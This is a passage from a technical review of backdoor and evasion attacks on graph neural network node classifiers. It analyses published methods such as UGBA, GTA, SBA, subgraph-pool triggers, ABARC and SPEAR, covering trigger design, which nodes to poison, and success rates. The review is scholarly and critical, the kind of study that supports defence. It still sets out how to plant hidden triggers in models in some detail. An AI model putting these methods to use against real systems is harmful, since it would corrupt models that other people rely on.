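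Takahashi drew 200 random combinations of target node, target class and attacked node for each distance. The features could take any value between 0 and 1, with no fixed budget.

| Layers in the GCN | Hops to the target | Success on Cora-ML | Success on CiteSeer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 2 | 92% | 100% |
| 2 | 3 | 0% | 8% |
| 2 | 4 | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 3 | 54% | 87% |
| 3 | 4 | 0% | 6% |
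| 4 | 4 | 17% | 64% |

On Cora-ML, the attack has no successes beyond the receptive field, which is consistent with the path argument. CiteSeer has two small exceptions, 8% and 6%, which Takahashi does not explain. The attack changes no links, so even the indirect effect on degrees cannot account for them. An error in measuring distances or counting successes is a more likely explanation than a real effect.

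The attack becomes weaker and less certain with distance. With changes of size 1 or less, attacks on Cora-ML succeeded more than 90% of the time from one hop away and about 40% of the time from two hops away.

The nodes in between matter as well. Takahashi scored each node two hops away by adding up 1/(number of neighbors) for every node that connects it to the target, which is a simplified path sum. On Cora-ML, attacking the node with the highest score succeeded 99% of the time with an average change of 4.8. The node with the lowest score gave 90% and an average change of 44.7. (If 1,433 features stay between 0 and 1, no change can be larger than about 38, so these figures may be squared distances.)

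*GNNBleed* (2023) shows the same decline with distance in an attack that infers private links. In a GCN trained on the LastFM dataset, perturbing each node changed other nodes less with every hop.

There is less evidence about how distance affects backdoors in node classifiers. Dai and colleagues attached every test trigger directly to its target, so their success rates cover only the shortest distance. In the universal attack by Dai, Zhu and Luo, the fake nodes are two hops from the target. But the target also links directly to real nodes of the target class, which push its prediction toward that class too, so the fake nodes are not the only cause of the attack's success.

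Xi and colleagues varied the depth of a backdoored GCN. The attack's success rate rose from 95.4% with one layer to 98.0% with two and 99.1% with three. These models classified whole molecules that contained the trigger, so there was no target node at a distance from it. The result suggests that deeper models can learn a trigger slightly better, but it doesn't show how far a trigger node's effect reaches.

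### Linking the trigger to the target's neighbors

Chen and colleagues compared a trigger node linked only to the target with one linked to both the target and its neighbors. They tested six target classes on each dataset.

| Dataset | Class 1, target only | Class 1, target and neighbors | Six-class average, target only | Six-class average, target and neighbors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlogCatalog | 87.48% | 99.47% | 82% | 97% |
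| Cora | 59.96% | 75.80% | 54% | 76% |
| Flickr | 72.84% | 84.29% | 83% | 95% |

They conclude that a trigger node can attack a target without a direct link if the attacker chooses its other links carefully. The experiment doesn't test this, because the trigger node had a direct link in both conditions. The claim is still plausible, because in the two-layer example a trigger node linked only to the target's four neighbors has a weight of 0.13, compared with 0.19 for a direct link.

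The benefit of the extra links is harder to explain. They give the trigger node more paths to the target, but they also raise that node's degree, which lowers the weight of each path. The total weight falls slightly for the target with four neighbors, from 0.19 to 0.17, but rises from 0.036 to 0.16 for the target with 100 neighbors, as long as those neighbors have few links of their own. A single link is also most likely to fail on well-connected nodes, so they may account for much of the gain on Cora.

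That explanation works less well for BlogCatalog, where the average node has 66 neighbors. If every node had exactly 66, the extra links would cut the trigger node's weight from 0.044 to 0.015. Uneven degrees or the effect of ReLU may explain why the success rate rose anyway. Chen and colleagues left finding the most effective links to future work.

### When the whole neighborhood is the target

In *Graph Backdoor*'s attack on node classification, the attacker picks a small subgraph g of the existing graph and replaces it with a trigger subgraph. The goal is for the backdoored model to assign every unlabeled node within K hops of g to the target class, where K is the number of layers in the model. Xi and colleagues chose K because the trigger's features can't reach nodes farther away.

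Training uses two losses. One penalizes predictions other than the target class for nodes within K hops of the trigger, and the other penalizes changes from the clean model's predictions for nodes farther away.

Xi and colleagues tested the attack on 100 randomly chosen subgraphs in each of two graphs. The target class was assigned to 89.7% of the unlabeled nodes within K hops in a network of 5,664 Bitcoin transactions, and to 69.1% in a network of 12,539 Facebook pages. They suggest that the Facebook graph's binary features made it harder to attack. Dilution may be another reason, since Facebook nodes have 17 neighbors on average, compared with 7 for Bitcoin. The target class also makes up 27% of the nodes in the Bitcoin graph and 10% in the Facebook graph, and the definition of the success rate does not exclude nodes that already belong to that class.

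These rates average over all nodes within K hops of the trigger, including the trigger's own nodes, so comparing them with rates for directly attached triggers would be misleading. Xi and colleagues report only the average, without the breakdown by hop that would have measured the effect of distance in a backdoored node classifier.

A larger trigger does not always work better. As Xi and colleagues increased the trigger's size from 3 to 15 nodes, the success rate first rose and then dropped slightly. They suggest that the number of nodes within K hops eventually grows faster than the trigger's influence. Adding nodes could lower the success rate when the attacker could change only 1% of the features, but raised it when the attacker could change 50%.

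### Effects on other nodes

A trigger meant to change only one prediction can also affect nearby nodes. In the two-layer example, a trigger node linked to the target has a weight of 0.053 at each of the target's four neighbors. The features that cut class c's lead at the target by 0.96 cut it by about 0.26 at each neighbor, enough to change the predicted class of a neighbor already close to the decision boundary.

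Linking the trigger node to the target's neighbors as well increases its effect on nearby nodes. Its weight at each neighbor rises to 0.083, and its features also reach the neighbors' other neighbors, 12 more nodes in this example, with a weight of 0.03 at each. Some of the higher success rate that Chen and colleagues measured may therefore come with more changed predictions at nearby nodes.

Takahashi counted the other nodes whose predictions changed during an attack and called them "infected". On Cora-ML, an attack from one hop away infected 11 nodes on average, with a median of 4, and only 2% of these attacks infected none. From two hops away, the average was 22 and the median 13.5, because a more distant attack needs larger changes to the features. Adding a penalty for infected nodes lowered the one-hop average from 11.3 to 9.3 but hardly changed the two-hop average. These attacks altered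 existing nodes, which usually have several neighbors, so an injected trigger node with a single link may infect fewer.

One injected node can also be designed to mislead several nodes. *Single Node Injection Attack against Graph Neural Networks* (2021) used one node against groups of three targets that were at most two hops apart. The attack made a GCN misclassify 92.62% of the targets on Reddit and 95.42% on ogbn-products, but only 63.51% on Citeseer, where the features are discrete and the attacker can change only a few. The paper counted any wrong class as a success and tailored the node to a particular group, which is easier than forcing one chosen class with a reusable trigger.

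Clean accuracy often doesn't reflect side effects of this kind. If researchers measure it on a graph without triggers, no trigger is present to change a node's prediction. To measure the side effects, they would have to attach a trigger to one target and compare the predictions for its neighbors before and after.

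## Training a model to respond to injected trigger nodes

Unlike the neighboring backdoor, a poisoning attack teaches the model during training that a certain kind of neighbor means the target class.

### The attack in order

The attacker chooses nodes to poison, at random or by some rule, links a trigger to each, and labels the poisoned nodes with the target class. The victim then trains on the altered graph, and the attacker links triggers to the target nodes at test time.

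Dai and colleagues call their version UGBA, for unnoticeable graph backdoor attack. It poisons only unlabeled nodes, so the attacker adds false labels without overwriting true ones. In their experiments, about 10% of the nodes have true labels. For OGB-arxiv that is roughly 17,000 nodes, so 160 poisoned nodes increase the number of labels by only about 1%.

### Why training creates the association

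The victim minimizes a loss with two parts:

loss = Σ ℓ(f(v), y(v)) + Σ ℓ(f(v + g), t)

The first sum runs over the clean labeled nodes, where y(v) is the true class of node v. The second runs over the poisoned nodes, each with its trigger g attached and the target class t as its label. The loss ℓ is cross-entropy. The victim computes both as a single sum over all labeled nodes, unaware that some are poisoned.

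A model that ignores the trigger cannot make both sums small. Many poisoned nodes look like ordinary members of other classes, and the first sum contains similar nodes with their true labels, so only the trigger reliably separates the two groups.

A single training step in the simplified GNN from the earlier sections, where the score of class c is w(c) · h(v), makes this more precise. Write the representation of a poisoned node as a(v) + b, where a(v) comes from the node and its real neighbors, and b comes from the trigger. With a learning rate of η, each poisoned node changes the weight vector of the target class by

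η [1 − p(t)] [a(v) + b]

and each clean labeled node of another class changes it by

−η p(t) a(v)

where p(t) is the probability that the model currently gives to t. If w(t) moves toward a(v), then p(t) rises for similar clean nodes, and their updates largely cancel the movement. Clean nodes do not contain b, so nothing cancels the movement toward b, and it adds up over all the poisoned nodes.

More poisoned nodes should therefore strengthen the backdoor, because each one adds another copy of b. A trigger that resembles ordinary neighbors should be harder to learn, because clean nodes then also contain something like b. Zhang and colleagues similarly argued that, for whole graphs, a trigger should be a pattern that clean graphs lack.

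### Fixed random triggers

Zhang and colleagues' attack, which later papers call SBA (subgraph-based backdoor attack), uses the same random subgraph as its trigger every time. The original version picks random nodes in a graph and replaces the links among them with the trigger's links, without adding any nodes. One of three random-graph models generates the trigger's links. The most effective was the simplest, which links every pair of nodes with the same probability. The other two produce subgraphs that resemble natural networks, so they stand out less from clean data.

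On a Twitter dataset, where each graph describes one user's contacts, the backdoored model assigned 90% of the triggered graphs to the target class. The graphs averaged 63 nodes, and the trigger was 30% of that size, or about 19 nodes. Each node's only feature was its number of links, so the trigger consisted only of a pattern of links.

Dai and colleagues adapted SBA to node classification by attaching a fixed subgraph of three new nodes to each poisoned node. Three nodes can have at most three links among them, which allows few distinctive patterns, so the trigger depends mostly on its node features. SBA-Samp copies these features from random real nodes, while SBA-Gen draws them from a normal distribution with the mean and variance of the real features. The weak results below therefore apply to small random triggers in node classification and are little evidence about how SBA performs in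 its original setting.

### Triggers computed for each node

Xi and colleagues introduced the main alternative, the graph trojaning attack (GTA), which computes a different trigger for each place where the attacker inserts one. They compared it with two optimized fixed triggers. The table gives the success rates for node classification when the attacker tampers with the model's parameters and replaces an existing subgraph.

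| Trigger | Bitcoin | Facebook |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, fully linked, one optimized feature vector for all its nodes | 52.1% | 42.6% |
| Fixed, with optimized links and separate features for each node | 68.6% | 59.6% |
| Computed for each location (GTA) | 89.7% | 69.1% |

SBA's trigger is both fixed and random, so comparing it with GTA doesn't isolate the effect of tailoring. All three triggers here are optimized, and the last two rows show that tailoring alone adds 21 percentage points on Bitcoin and about 10 on Facebook.

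To tailor a trigger to each node, the attacker trains a generator, a small neural network that takes the node under attack as input and outputs a trigger for it. UGBA's generator reads the node's own features and outputs a feature vector for each trigger node, along with the links among the trigger nodes. The attacker trains the generator against a surrogate GCN, whose weights depend on the triggers in its training data, while the best triggers depend on those weights. Retraining the surrogate after every change to the generator would take too long, so Dai and colleagues alternate between the two. They fix the generator and take five gradient steps on the surrogate with the two-part loss, then fix the surrogate and take one step on the generator, and repeat. The generator's loss is low when the surrogate assigns triggered nodes to the target class. This loss covers all nodes in the training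 graph, not only the poisoned ones, so that the triggers also work on new nodes. An extra term keeps trigger nodes similar to the nodes they are linked to.

GTA's original generator takes more of the graph as input. An attention network encodes each node, along with its surroundings, in the subgraph that the trigger will replace. The generator computes the trigger's features from these encodings and links two trigger nodes if their encodings are similar enough. Xi and colleagues also found that the alternating updates can make the model drift away from a fully trained one, so they periodically retrain it thoroughly, for example every 20 rounds.

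The attack takes little computation. Dai and colleagues needed 42 seconds on one GPU to train UGBA's generator on OGB-arxiv, compared with 38 seconds for GTA. At test time, attacking one more node takes about 0.002 seconds.

### How many poisoned nodes it takes

Dai and colleagues measured the effect of the budget using the OGB-arxiv dataset, a GraphSAGE model and three-node triggers. All three attacks poisoned randomly selected nodes.

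| Poisoned nodes | SBA-Samp | SBA-Gen | GTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.06% | 0.08% | 37.4% |
| 240 | 1.7% | 18.1% | 62.4% |
| 400 | 10.8% | 32.1% | 72.4% |
| 800 | 34.5% | 54.3% | 82.7% |
| 2,400 | 75.5% | 85.9% | 94.8% |

As predicted from the training step, every attack improves with more poisoned nodes, and SBA-Samp, whose trigger nodes have the features of real nodes, is the hardest to learn. But the model learns even a random trigger with enough repetition. The 2,400 poisoned nodes make up 1.4% of the graph but increase the number of labels by around 15%.

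The SBA figures at the largest budget are uncertain. Dai and colleagues describe the settings in a second table as the same, but there they report 61.0% for SBA-Samp and 70.8% for SBA-Gen. GTA's figure is 94.8% in both tables.

GTA's lead at 80 poisoned nodes may not come entirely from poisoning. Its generator searches for features that move the surrogate toward the target class, and the neighboring backdoor showed that such features can work on a model trained on clean data. The experiment starts at 80 poisoned nodes, so it doesn't show how much of GTA's success depends on poisoning. Testing the same triggers on a model trained with no poisoned nodes would measure how well they work without it.

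The size of the trigger matters less. In another test of UGBA on OGB-arxiv, the success rate was 83.0% with one trigger node and 98.9% with two, and it stayed between 97.8% and 98.9% with three to five. The jump from one node to two is large given how little the trigger's message-passing weight changes. In the example of a target with four neighbors and a two-layer GCN, the total weight is 0.19 for a single trigger node and 0.21 for a chain of two. The reason may be UGBA's similarity term, which requires a lone trigger node to resemble the target. A second node in a chain only has to resemble the first, so it can differ more from the target and carry stronger evidence for the target class.

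### Which nodes to poison

Random selection can waste part of the poisoning budget on near-duplicate nodes. If ten poisoned nodes come from the same part of the graph, the model may learn to respond to the trigger there but do so less reliably elsewhere. UGBA therefore tries to poison nodes of each kind found in the graph.

The attacker first trains a GCN on the clean labels and uses it to compute a representation and a predicted class for every unlabeled node. For each class except the target, a clustering algorithm (K-means) divides the representations into K clusters. Each node then gets a score:

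m(v) = distance from v to its cluster's center + λ · degree of v

A node near the center is typical of its cluster, so a trigger that works on it should also work on the nodes around it. The degree term is meant to protect clean accuracy, because a false label on a well-connected node affects the predictions for many neighbors, which a defender might notice. The constant λ weights the degree term.

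The attacker takes the same number of nodes from each cluster. On OGB-arxiv, 160 poisoned nodes spread over the 39 other classes come to about four per class.

Dai and colleagues write, in both the main text and the appendix, that the last step takes the nodes with the "highest scores", but this contradicts the aim of their method. A typical node with few links has a low score. With λ = 0.1, a node at distance 1 with 4 links scores 1.4, and a node at distance 2 with 50 links scores 7. Taking the highest scores would select the untypical, well-connected nodes that the method is supposed to avoid. They almost certainly meant "lowest", although confirming which rule produced the published results would require checking the released code.

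To test the selection rule, Dai and colleagues replaced it with a random choice and kept the rest of UGBA unchanged. The success rate was lower and varied considerably more between runs on both Pubmed and OGB-arxiv. Dai and colleagues also attribute UGBA's lead over GTA to the selection rule, but that comparison is weaker evidence because the two attacks also have different generators.

They also compared UGBA with GBAST on Pubmed. GBAST, an attack by Sheng and colleagues, prioritizes nodes with many links and short paths to the rest of the graph. Against a GCN, GBAST succeeded 55.1% of the time and UGBA 96.3%. The two attacks use different triggers, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of node choice either.

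### Results without a defense

With 160 poisoned nodes on OGB-arxiv and no defense, UGBA's success rate averaged 96.59% across three architectures, compared with 75.01% for GTA and 11.26% for SBA-Gen.

| Attack | GCN | GraphSAGE | GAT | Average | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UGBA | 98.8% | 91.0% | 100% | 96.59% | 64.10% |
| GTA | 75.2% | 55.5% | 94.3% | 75.01% | 65.54% |
| SBA-Gen | 1.8% | 6.2% | 25.8% | 11.26% | 65.43% |
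| SBA-Samp | 0.3% | 0.5% | 1.1% | 0.65% | 65.53% |

A clean model has an accuracy of 65.50%. UGBA lowers this by 1.4 points, and the other attacks barely change it. The surrogate was a GCN, yet UGBA and GTA both worked best against GAT. This may be because a GAT can give a trigger node far more weight than a GCN would, but Dai and colleagues did not measure the attention weights. GraphSAGE was the most resistant to both attacks. It keeps a node's own representation separate from its neighbors', which may limit a trigger node's influence.

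UGBA's lead is smaller on the other graphs. It averaged 96.95% on Cora and 97.43% on Flickr, while GTA averaged 90.25% and 88.64%. GTA's averages are lower because of its attacks on GAT, where its results varied widely between runs. Against GCN and GraphSAGE, GTA matched or beat UGBA on both graphs. On Flickr, for example, GTA reached 99.9% against GCN and 99.7% against GraphSAGE, while UGBA reached 96.9% and 98.9%. So careful node selection appears to matter most on a large graph with many classes and few poisoned nodes.

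(On Pubmed the main table gives 92.27% for UGBA and 86.64% for GTA, but the separate results for the three architectures average 97.4% and 92.2%. UGBA leads by about five points either way.)

All of these experiments used class 0 as the target. The neighboring backdoor's success rate varied widely with the target class, so results for one class may not be typical.

### Several target classes at once

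An attacker may want to choose the class at test time, using one trigger to make an account look like a business and another to make it look like a private user. The model must then learn a separate association for each class. *Graph Neural Backdoor* (2024), a survey, lists attacks with several targets from 2023 and 2024. According to *Krait* (2024), a paper on attacks against graph prompt tuning, an earlier attack of this kind covered only a few classes, such as two or four.

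*Attack by Yourself* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024; published at NeurIPS 2025) extended UGBA to several classes by training one generator for each. On Flickr, which has seven classes, the average success rate fell from 99.7% to 24.7%.

| Target classes | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UGBA's success rate on Flickr | 99.7% | 98.1% | 65.5% | 49.2% | 34.6% | 29.9% | 24.7% |

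When averaged over all seven classes as targets, SBA scored 14.3%, no better than a trigger with no effect. Each node's unchanged prediction matches exactly one of the seven classes, so a trigger that changes no predictions still scores 1/7.

With three or more classes, the average multiplied by the number of classes stays between 173 and 197 percentage points. This is roughly the total expected if the attack worked for two classes and failed for the others. The averages alone can't confirm this, since an attack equally weak for every class would give the same totals.

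Li and colleagues blame the generators, which they say are too small and take too little account of the differences between classes. Their own results cast doubt on this. GTA also uses a generator, and it reached 93.1% on Flickr with all seven classes. UGBA reached 83.1% on Cora, which also has seven classes, and 63.7% on OGB-arxiv, which has 40. The problem seems specific to UGBA on Flickr. One possible cause is that Flickr's classes are unbalanced, which Li and colleagues mention. Another is UGBA's similarity term, which GTA lacks.

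The number of poisoned nodes may also contribute. Li and colleagues poisoned 300 nodes on Flickr, or about 43 per class when there are seven classes. Dai and colleagues poisoned 80 for a single class.

### A pool of subgraphs from the graph itself

In place of generators, Li and colleagues use a pool of triggers for each class, and they take the initial triggers from the graph under attack. They start from random nodes and collect hundreds of small subgraphs by following the links outward. Then they train a clean GCN and attach each subgraph to the nodes they plan to poison, which they choose with UGBA's clustering method. For each subgraph they compute the average change in the predicted probabilities:

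shift(g) = average over v of [f(v + g) − f(v)]

This is a vector with one entry per class. If a subgraph's largest entry is above 0.2, the attacker adds the subgraph to the pool for that entry's class. Each pool holds at most 40 subgraphs. The attacker therefore starts with triggers that already move a clean model toward the intended class, and poisoning only has to strengthen the effect.

To attack a target node, the attacker searches the pool of the desired class for the subgraph whose features are most similar to the target's. The attacker then links the target to the most similar node in that subgraph and to any other nodes in it above a similarity threshold.

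Li and colleagues then optimize the pool against a surrogate model, using the same alternating procedure as UGBA, so the final triggers are altered versions of real subgraphs. They argue that triggers from the original graph preserve its feature distribution. This argument holds for the initial triggers, but the optimization can weaken it.

The table compares undefended success rates, averaged over all classes as targets and over GCN, GAT and GraphSAGE.

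| Dataset | Classes | Poisoned nodes | Trigger with no effect | GTA | UGBA | Subgraph pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 7 | 100 | 14.3% | 87.7% | 83.1% | 97.4% |
| Pubmed | 3 | 150 | 33.3% | 86.9% | 88.9% | 96.4% |
| Bitcoin | 3 | 300 | 33.3% | 79.2% | 76.4% | 90.6% |
| Facebook | 4 | 100 | 25.0% | 76.0% | 84.9% | 91.7% |
| Flickr | 7 | 300 | 14.3% | 93.1% | 24.6% | 90.4% |
| OGB-arxiv | 40 | 800 | 2.5% | 68.4% | 63.7% | 83.8% |

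The pool has the highest success rate on every graph except Flickr, where GTA's is slightly higher. But GTA lowers clean accuracy on Flickr from 45.9% to 42.6%, while the pool lowers it only to 44.5%. The result on OGB-arxiv is the most impressive, because the 800 poisoned nodes are spread over 40 classes, which leaves only 20 for each. The pool's success rate also varies by architecture. On Flickr it is 98.6% against GCN but 78.1% against GAT.

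The Bitcoin row is less trustworthy. Clean accuracy is 78.3% for the clean model and every attack, with almost no variation between runs, probably because the models assign nearly all untriggered nodes to the largest class. If so, the unchanged accuracy doesn't show that the backdoor is well hidden.

Li and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time on Flickr, where the full version had a success rate of 89.4% in this test. Starting from random features lowered the rate the most, to 61.5%. Picking a random subgraph from the right pool lowered it to 69.8%, and starting from random links lowered it to 82.0%. Standard deviations for these variants were as high as 37 points, so the ranking is rough.

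Linking only one trigger node to the target gave 75.3%. Some of the pool's advantage over UGBA therefore comes from its extra links, as expected from the message-passing weights. But 75.3% is three times UGBA's result on this graph, so the extra links can't explain most of the advantage.

The success rate on Flickr peaked with a pool of 40 subgraphs per class and then declined, which Li and colleagues attribute to poorly optimized triggers in the larger pools. *Cross-Paradigm Graph Backdoor Attacks with Promptable Subgraph Triggers* (2025) describes a later attack that also uses a set of triggers, and whose success rate on Cora hardly changed between 20 and 100 triggers. In both papers, the gains from adding nodes to each trigger leveled off, and the researchers chose five nodes.

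### Graphs with several types of nodes

In a heterogeneous graph, the types of nodes and links restrict what an attacker can connect. Suppose a bibliographic graph links each paper only to its authors and its venue. If the model classifies papers, the poisoned nodes are papers, so the attacker has to inject a fake author or venue as the trigger node. Two attacks from 2025, HeteroBA and HeteroHBA, inject new nodes into heterogeneous graphs, unlike the attack mentioned earlier that uses an existing node as its trigger.

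The attacker can also link a fake author to real papers of the target class. A two-layer model passes those papers' features through the fake author to the target node, so the attacker does not have to invent all the evidence for that class.

Node types also affect dilution. Some models average a node's neighbors separately for each type, then combine the averages. In these models, a fake author added to a paper with three real authors contributes a quarter of the author average, however many neighbors of other types the paper has. An attacker can therefore gain influence by injecting a node of a type that few of the target's neighbors have.

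## Triggers placed in a node's own features

An attacker who can edit the target node's features can use that edit as the trigger instead of adding another node. The edit must still affect the prediction after message passing mixes the node's features with those of its neighbors.

### How a changed feature reaches the prediction

A feature trigger adds no links, so the shift formula for the simplified GNN reduces to a single term:

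Δh(v) = π(v, v) Δx(v)

Δx(v) is the change to the target's features, and π(v, v) is the weight with which a node's own features reach its final representation. In a two-layer linear GCN, the features can stay at the node in both layers by using its self-link twice, or cross to a neighbor in the first layer and return in the second. On a tree where every node has degree d, every link and self-link has weight 1/(d + 1). One path stays at the node and d paths return to it, so

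π(v, v) = (1 + d) / (d + 1)² = 1/(d + 1)

For a node with four neighbors, this is 0.2, of which the self-link supplies 0.04 and the four return paths supply 0.16.

A trigger node linked to the same target has nearly the same weight, 0.19, but degree and depth affect the two kinds of trigger differently. The table uses the example graph from the earlier sections, in which every real node except the 100-neighbor target has four neighbors before the attack.

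| Target and model | Weight of the target's own features | Weight of a linked trigger node |
|---|---|---|
| 4 neighbors, two-layer GCN | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| 100 neighbors, two-layer GCN | 0.20 | 0.036 |
| 4 neighbors, two-layer mean aggregation | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| 100 neighbors, two-layer mean aggregation | 0.20 | 0.005 |
| 4 neighbors, three-layer GCN | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| 100 neighbors, three-layer GCN | 0.04 | 0.032 |

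In a two-layer model, a trigger node has less weight when the target has many links, but the target's own features keep their weight if its neighbors have few links. These neighbors take in a good part of the target's features in the first layer and pass them back in the second. If the neighbors also had 100 links each, the weight of the target's own features would fall to about 0.01. In the GCN, the combined weight of the other nodes also grows with the target's degree, so the target's own features fall from 20% of the total weight to about 5%. With mean aggregation, they stay at 20%.

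A third layer halves the weight at the target with four neighbors. On a tree, a path can return to its starting node only after an even number of crossings between nodes, so every three-step return path must include at least one self-link. This leaves 13 paths, each with weight 1/125.

Changing a node's features also affects the class scores of nearby nodes. In the two-layer tree with four neighbors per node, the changed features have a weight of 0.08 at each neighbor and 0.04 at each of the 12 nodes two hops away. If the attacker switches on two features that favor the target class t over class c by 3 and 2, as in the earlier worked example, c's lead falls by 1.0 at the target node, 0.4 at each neighbor and 0.2 at each node two hops away. The trigger node in that example cut c's lead by about the same amount at the target node (0.96) but by only 0.26 at each neighbor.

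The spread can also weaken the backdoor during training. If a poisoned node has clean labeled neighbors, the model trains on a diluted copy of the trigger paired with those neighbors' true classes.

GraphSAGE keeps a node's own representation separate from its neighbors', so a feature trigger can affect the prediction without first being averaged with their features. In a GAT, changing the target's features also changes the attention weights on its links, so the linear formula no longer holds.

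### Most important or least important features?

The attacker can set every feature of a trigger node but can change only some of the target's own features without making it unrecognizable. Several papers choose which features to change by using an explanation method, which estimates which inputs mattered most for a prediction.

*Explainability-based Backdoor Attacks Against Graph Neural Networks* (Xu, Xue and Picek, 2021) uses GraphLIME to choose which node features form the trigger. To explain a node's prediction, GraphLIME fits a simpler nonlinear model to the surrounding nodes and ranks features by how well they account for the predictions there. The attacker sets the n highest-ranked or n lowest-ranked features of each poisoned node to 1, relabels the node as the target class and retrains the model.

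The experiments used a GAT on Cora and CiteSeer in the transductive setting. One fifth of the nodes had labels, and the attacker poisoned 15% of those, or about 81 nodes on Cora. The trigger covered 10% of the features, about 143 words on Cora and 370 on CiteSeer. The experiments also included triggers with randomly chosen features.

In *Rethinking the Trigger-injecting Position in Graph Backdoor Attack* (2023), Xu, Abad and Picek repeated the comparison with GNNExplainer, which learns a mask over a node's features and surrounding links to find the ones that contribute most to the model's prediction for that node. They halved the trigger to 5% of the features, poisoned 10% of the labeled nodes, added a GCN and averaged the results over ten runs. They did not test random features.

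The table gives each success rate with the loss of clean accuracy, in percentage points, in brackets.

| Study and model | Dataset | Random features | Most important | Least important |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphLIME, GAT | Cora | 86.0% (2.2) | 84.1% (0.7) | 84.2% (2.0) |
| GraphLIME, GAT | CiteSeer | 96.4% (1.7) | 95.3% (1.4) | 96.3% (1.7) |
| GNNExplainer, GAT | Cora | – | 97.9% (0.3) | 99.9% (0.3) |
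| GNNExplainer, GAT | CiteSeer | – | 98.5% (0.7) | 99.9% (0.8) |
| GNNExplainer, GCN | Cora | – | 90.1% (0.3) | 98.7% (0.3) |
| GNNExplainer, GCN | CiteSeer | – | 97.7% (0.3) | 99.0% (0.2) |

In the GraphLIME study, choosing features at random gave a higher success rate on both datasets than choosing them by importance. Xu, Xue and Picek still recommend using the least important features because they expect a defender to notice changes there less often. They did not test this against a defense, and using the most important features reduced clean accuracy the least.

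In the GNNExplainer study, triggers placed in the least important features did better every time, usually by one or two points but by almost nine for the GCN on Cora. To find out why, Xu, Abad and Picek ran GNNExplainer again on the backdoored model and checked how many of the most important features were in the trigger. The overlap was generally high for nodes where the attack succeeded and low where it failed.

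The exception was the GCN on Cora with the trigger in the most important features. There the overlap was high even for the failures, and the model assigned all of those nodes to their original classes. Xu, Abad and Picek conclude that the model still recognized the words that pointed to the original class. This is likely because the features are binary. If an important word is already in the document, setting its feature to 1 changes nothing, so the evidence for the true class remains.

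Both triggers are large for such sparse data. A Cora document contains about 18 of the 1,433 listed words on average, so even the 5% trigger, at 72 words, can raise that number about fivefold. The model may partly be learning to assign documents with unusually many words to the target class, which would help explain why the choice of words usually made little difference.

The attack also does much worse in another group's tests. In *Adaptive Backdoor Attacks with Reasonable Constraints on Graph Neural Networks*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2025) measured a 40% success rate for the GraphLIME attack against a GAT on CiteSeer, where the original study had measured at least 95%. On Cora, the attack reached 75% against a GAT and lowered clean accuracy by 20 points. They used the inductive setting and gave the attacker 5% of the dataset, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable, but the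 gap between them is much larger than any difference between ranking methods.

### What values to write

Setting every chosen feature to 1 suits binary data. For other data, the attacker has to choose values, which can depend on the node.

Dong and colleagues call their attack ABARC. For node classification, it ranks each node's features with GNNExplainer and takes the top 30%. It then sets all of those features to one common value:

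new value = average of the chosen features + offset

The offset is as large as three constraints allow. The altered node must have a cosine similarity above 0.5 to the original, the new value must lie within the range found in the data, and the value must keep the feature's type, so whole-number features stay whole numbers.

In a worked example, a node has ten binary features. The attacker selects three, of which two are 1 and one is 0. Their average is 0.67, and the offset raises all three to 1. The altered node has a similarity of 0.82 to the original.

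On binary data, ABARC gives the same values as a fixed trigger, because the common value has to be 0 or 1 and the attack picks 1. Its values can adapt only when features have a wider range.

The constraints are also hard to reconcile with the settings on Cora, where thirty percent of the features is 430 words. If a document has 18 words and the attacker switches on 430, its similarity to the original can't exceed √(18/430), or about 0.2, well below the required 0.5. The experiments must therefore have used different features or relaxed a constraint.

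After the edit, ABARC compares the node with each neighbor and cuts the link if their similarity is below 0.5. One sentence in the paper gives the opposite rule, but the formula, the algorithm and the example all cut links to the less similar neighbors. In the worked example, ABARC cuts two of the node's four links. In a two-layer linear GCN where the neighbors have four links each, this raises the weight of the node's own features from 0.20 to 0.24. Cutting all four links would raise it to 1.

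On Cora, the published rule would cut almost every edge. A node with 430 words can't reach a similarity of 0.5 with a neighbor that has fewer than 108, so the rule would remove all its links to ordinary documents. The GNN would then classify the node from its own features alone, without dilution from its neighbors.

Cutting links may account for much of ABARC's success. Without a defense, its attack success rate ranges from 95.9% to 100% across GCN, GAT and GraphSAGE on Cora, CiteSeer and Flickr, and clean accuracy falls by at most 1.85 points. Dong and colleagues found that the success rate rose as they raised the similarity threshold for keeping a link, which cut more links. ABARC's results therefore provide little evidence of what a feature trigger can do while the graph stays the same.

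### Repairing the damage to the neighborhood

*Feature-Based Graph Backdoor Attack in the Node Classification Task* (2023) introduced NFTA, another attack that uses node features as triggers and also changes the graph's links. It found that the triggers disturb the similarity between neighbors. A GNN relies on this similarity because it averages each node's features with those of its neighbors. If the attacker gives a poisoned node a block of unusual features, the node no longer resembles its neighbors, and the average computed at each neighbor also changes.

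The survey *Graph Neural Backdoor* describes a feature attack that masks some of a node's features to create the trigger. The attack then modifies the links to make the triggered graph as smooth as possible, meaning that linked nodes have similar features. The smoothing is meant to limit the trigger's effect on what the model learns from the original data.

Like ABARC, NFTA repairs the features' fit by editing links, so the attacker gives up the main advantage of a feature trigger. NFTA also relies on binary features. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2025) criticize this in *SPEAR* because it limits the data the attack can be used on.

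### SPEAR: choosing the nodes and features

Ding and colleagues' attack, SPEAR, leaves every link in place. The attacker changes only a few features and has the same gray-box knowledge as in most of the trigger-node attacks. The experiments use the inductive setting.

The attacker first trains a GCN on the clean labels and computes its uncertainty about each unlabeled node:

H(v) = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

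The attacker measures a node's uncertainty by the entropy of the model's predicted probabilities. With two classes, the entropy is 0.69 when the model gives each class 50% and 0.06 when it gives them 99% and 1%. The attacker groups the nodes by predicted class and poisons the same number of nodes from each group, choosing the most uncertain ones.

Ding and colleagues argue that a confidently classified node has features that strongly indicate its true class. During training, those features would compete with the trigger and make the trigger's link to the target class harder to learn. UGBA, the trigger-node attack by Dai and colleagues, instead looks for nodes that are typical of their clusters.

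As printed, SPEAR's formula also selects some poisoned nodes that the model already assigns to the target class. The model can fit their labels without learning the trigger, so these nodes are probably a poor use of the poisoning budget. They make up a third of the poisoned nodes on Pubmed, which has three classes, but only a fortieth on OGB-arxiv.

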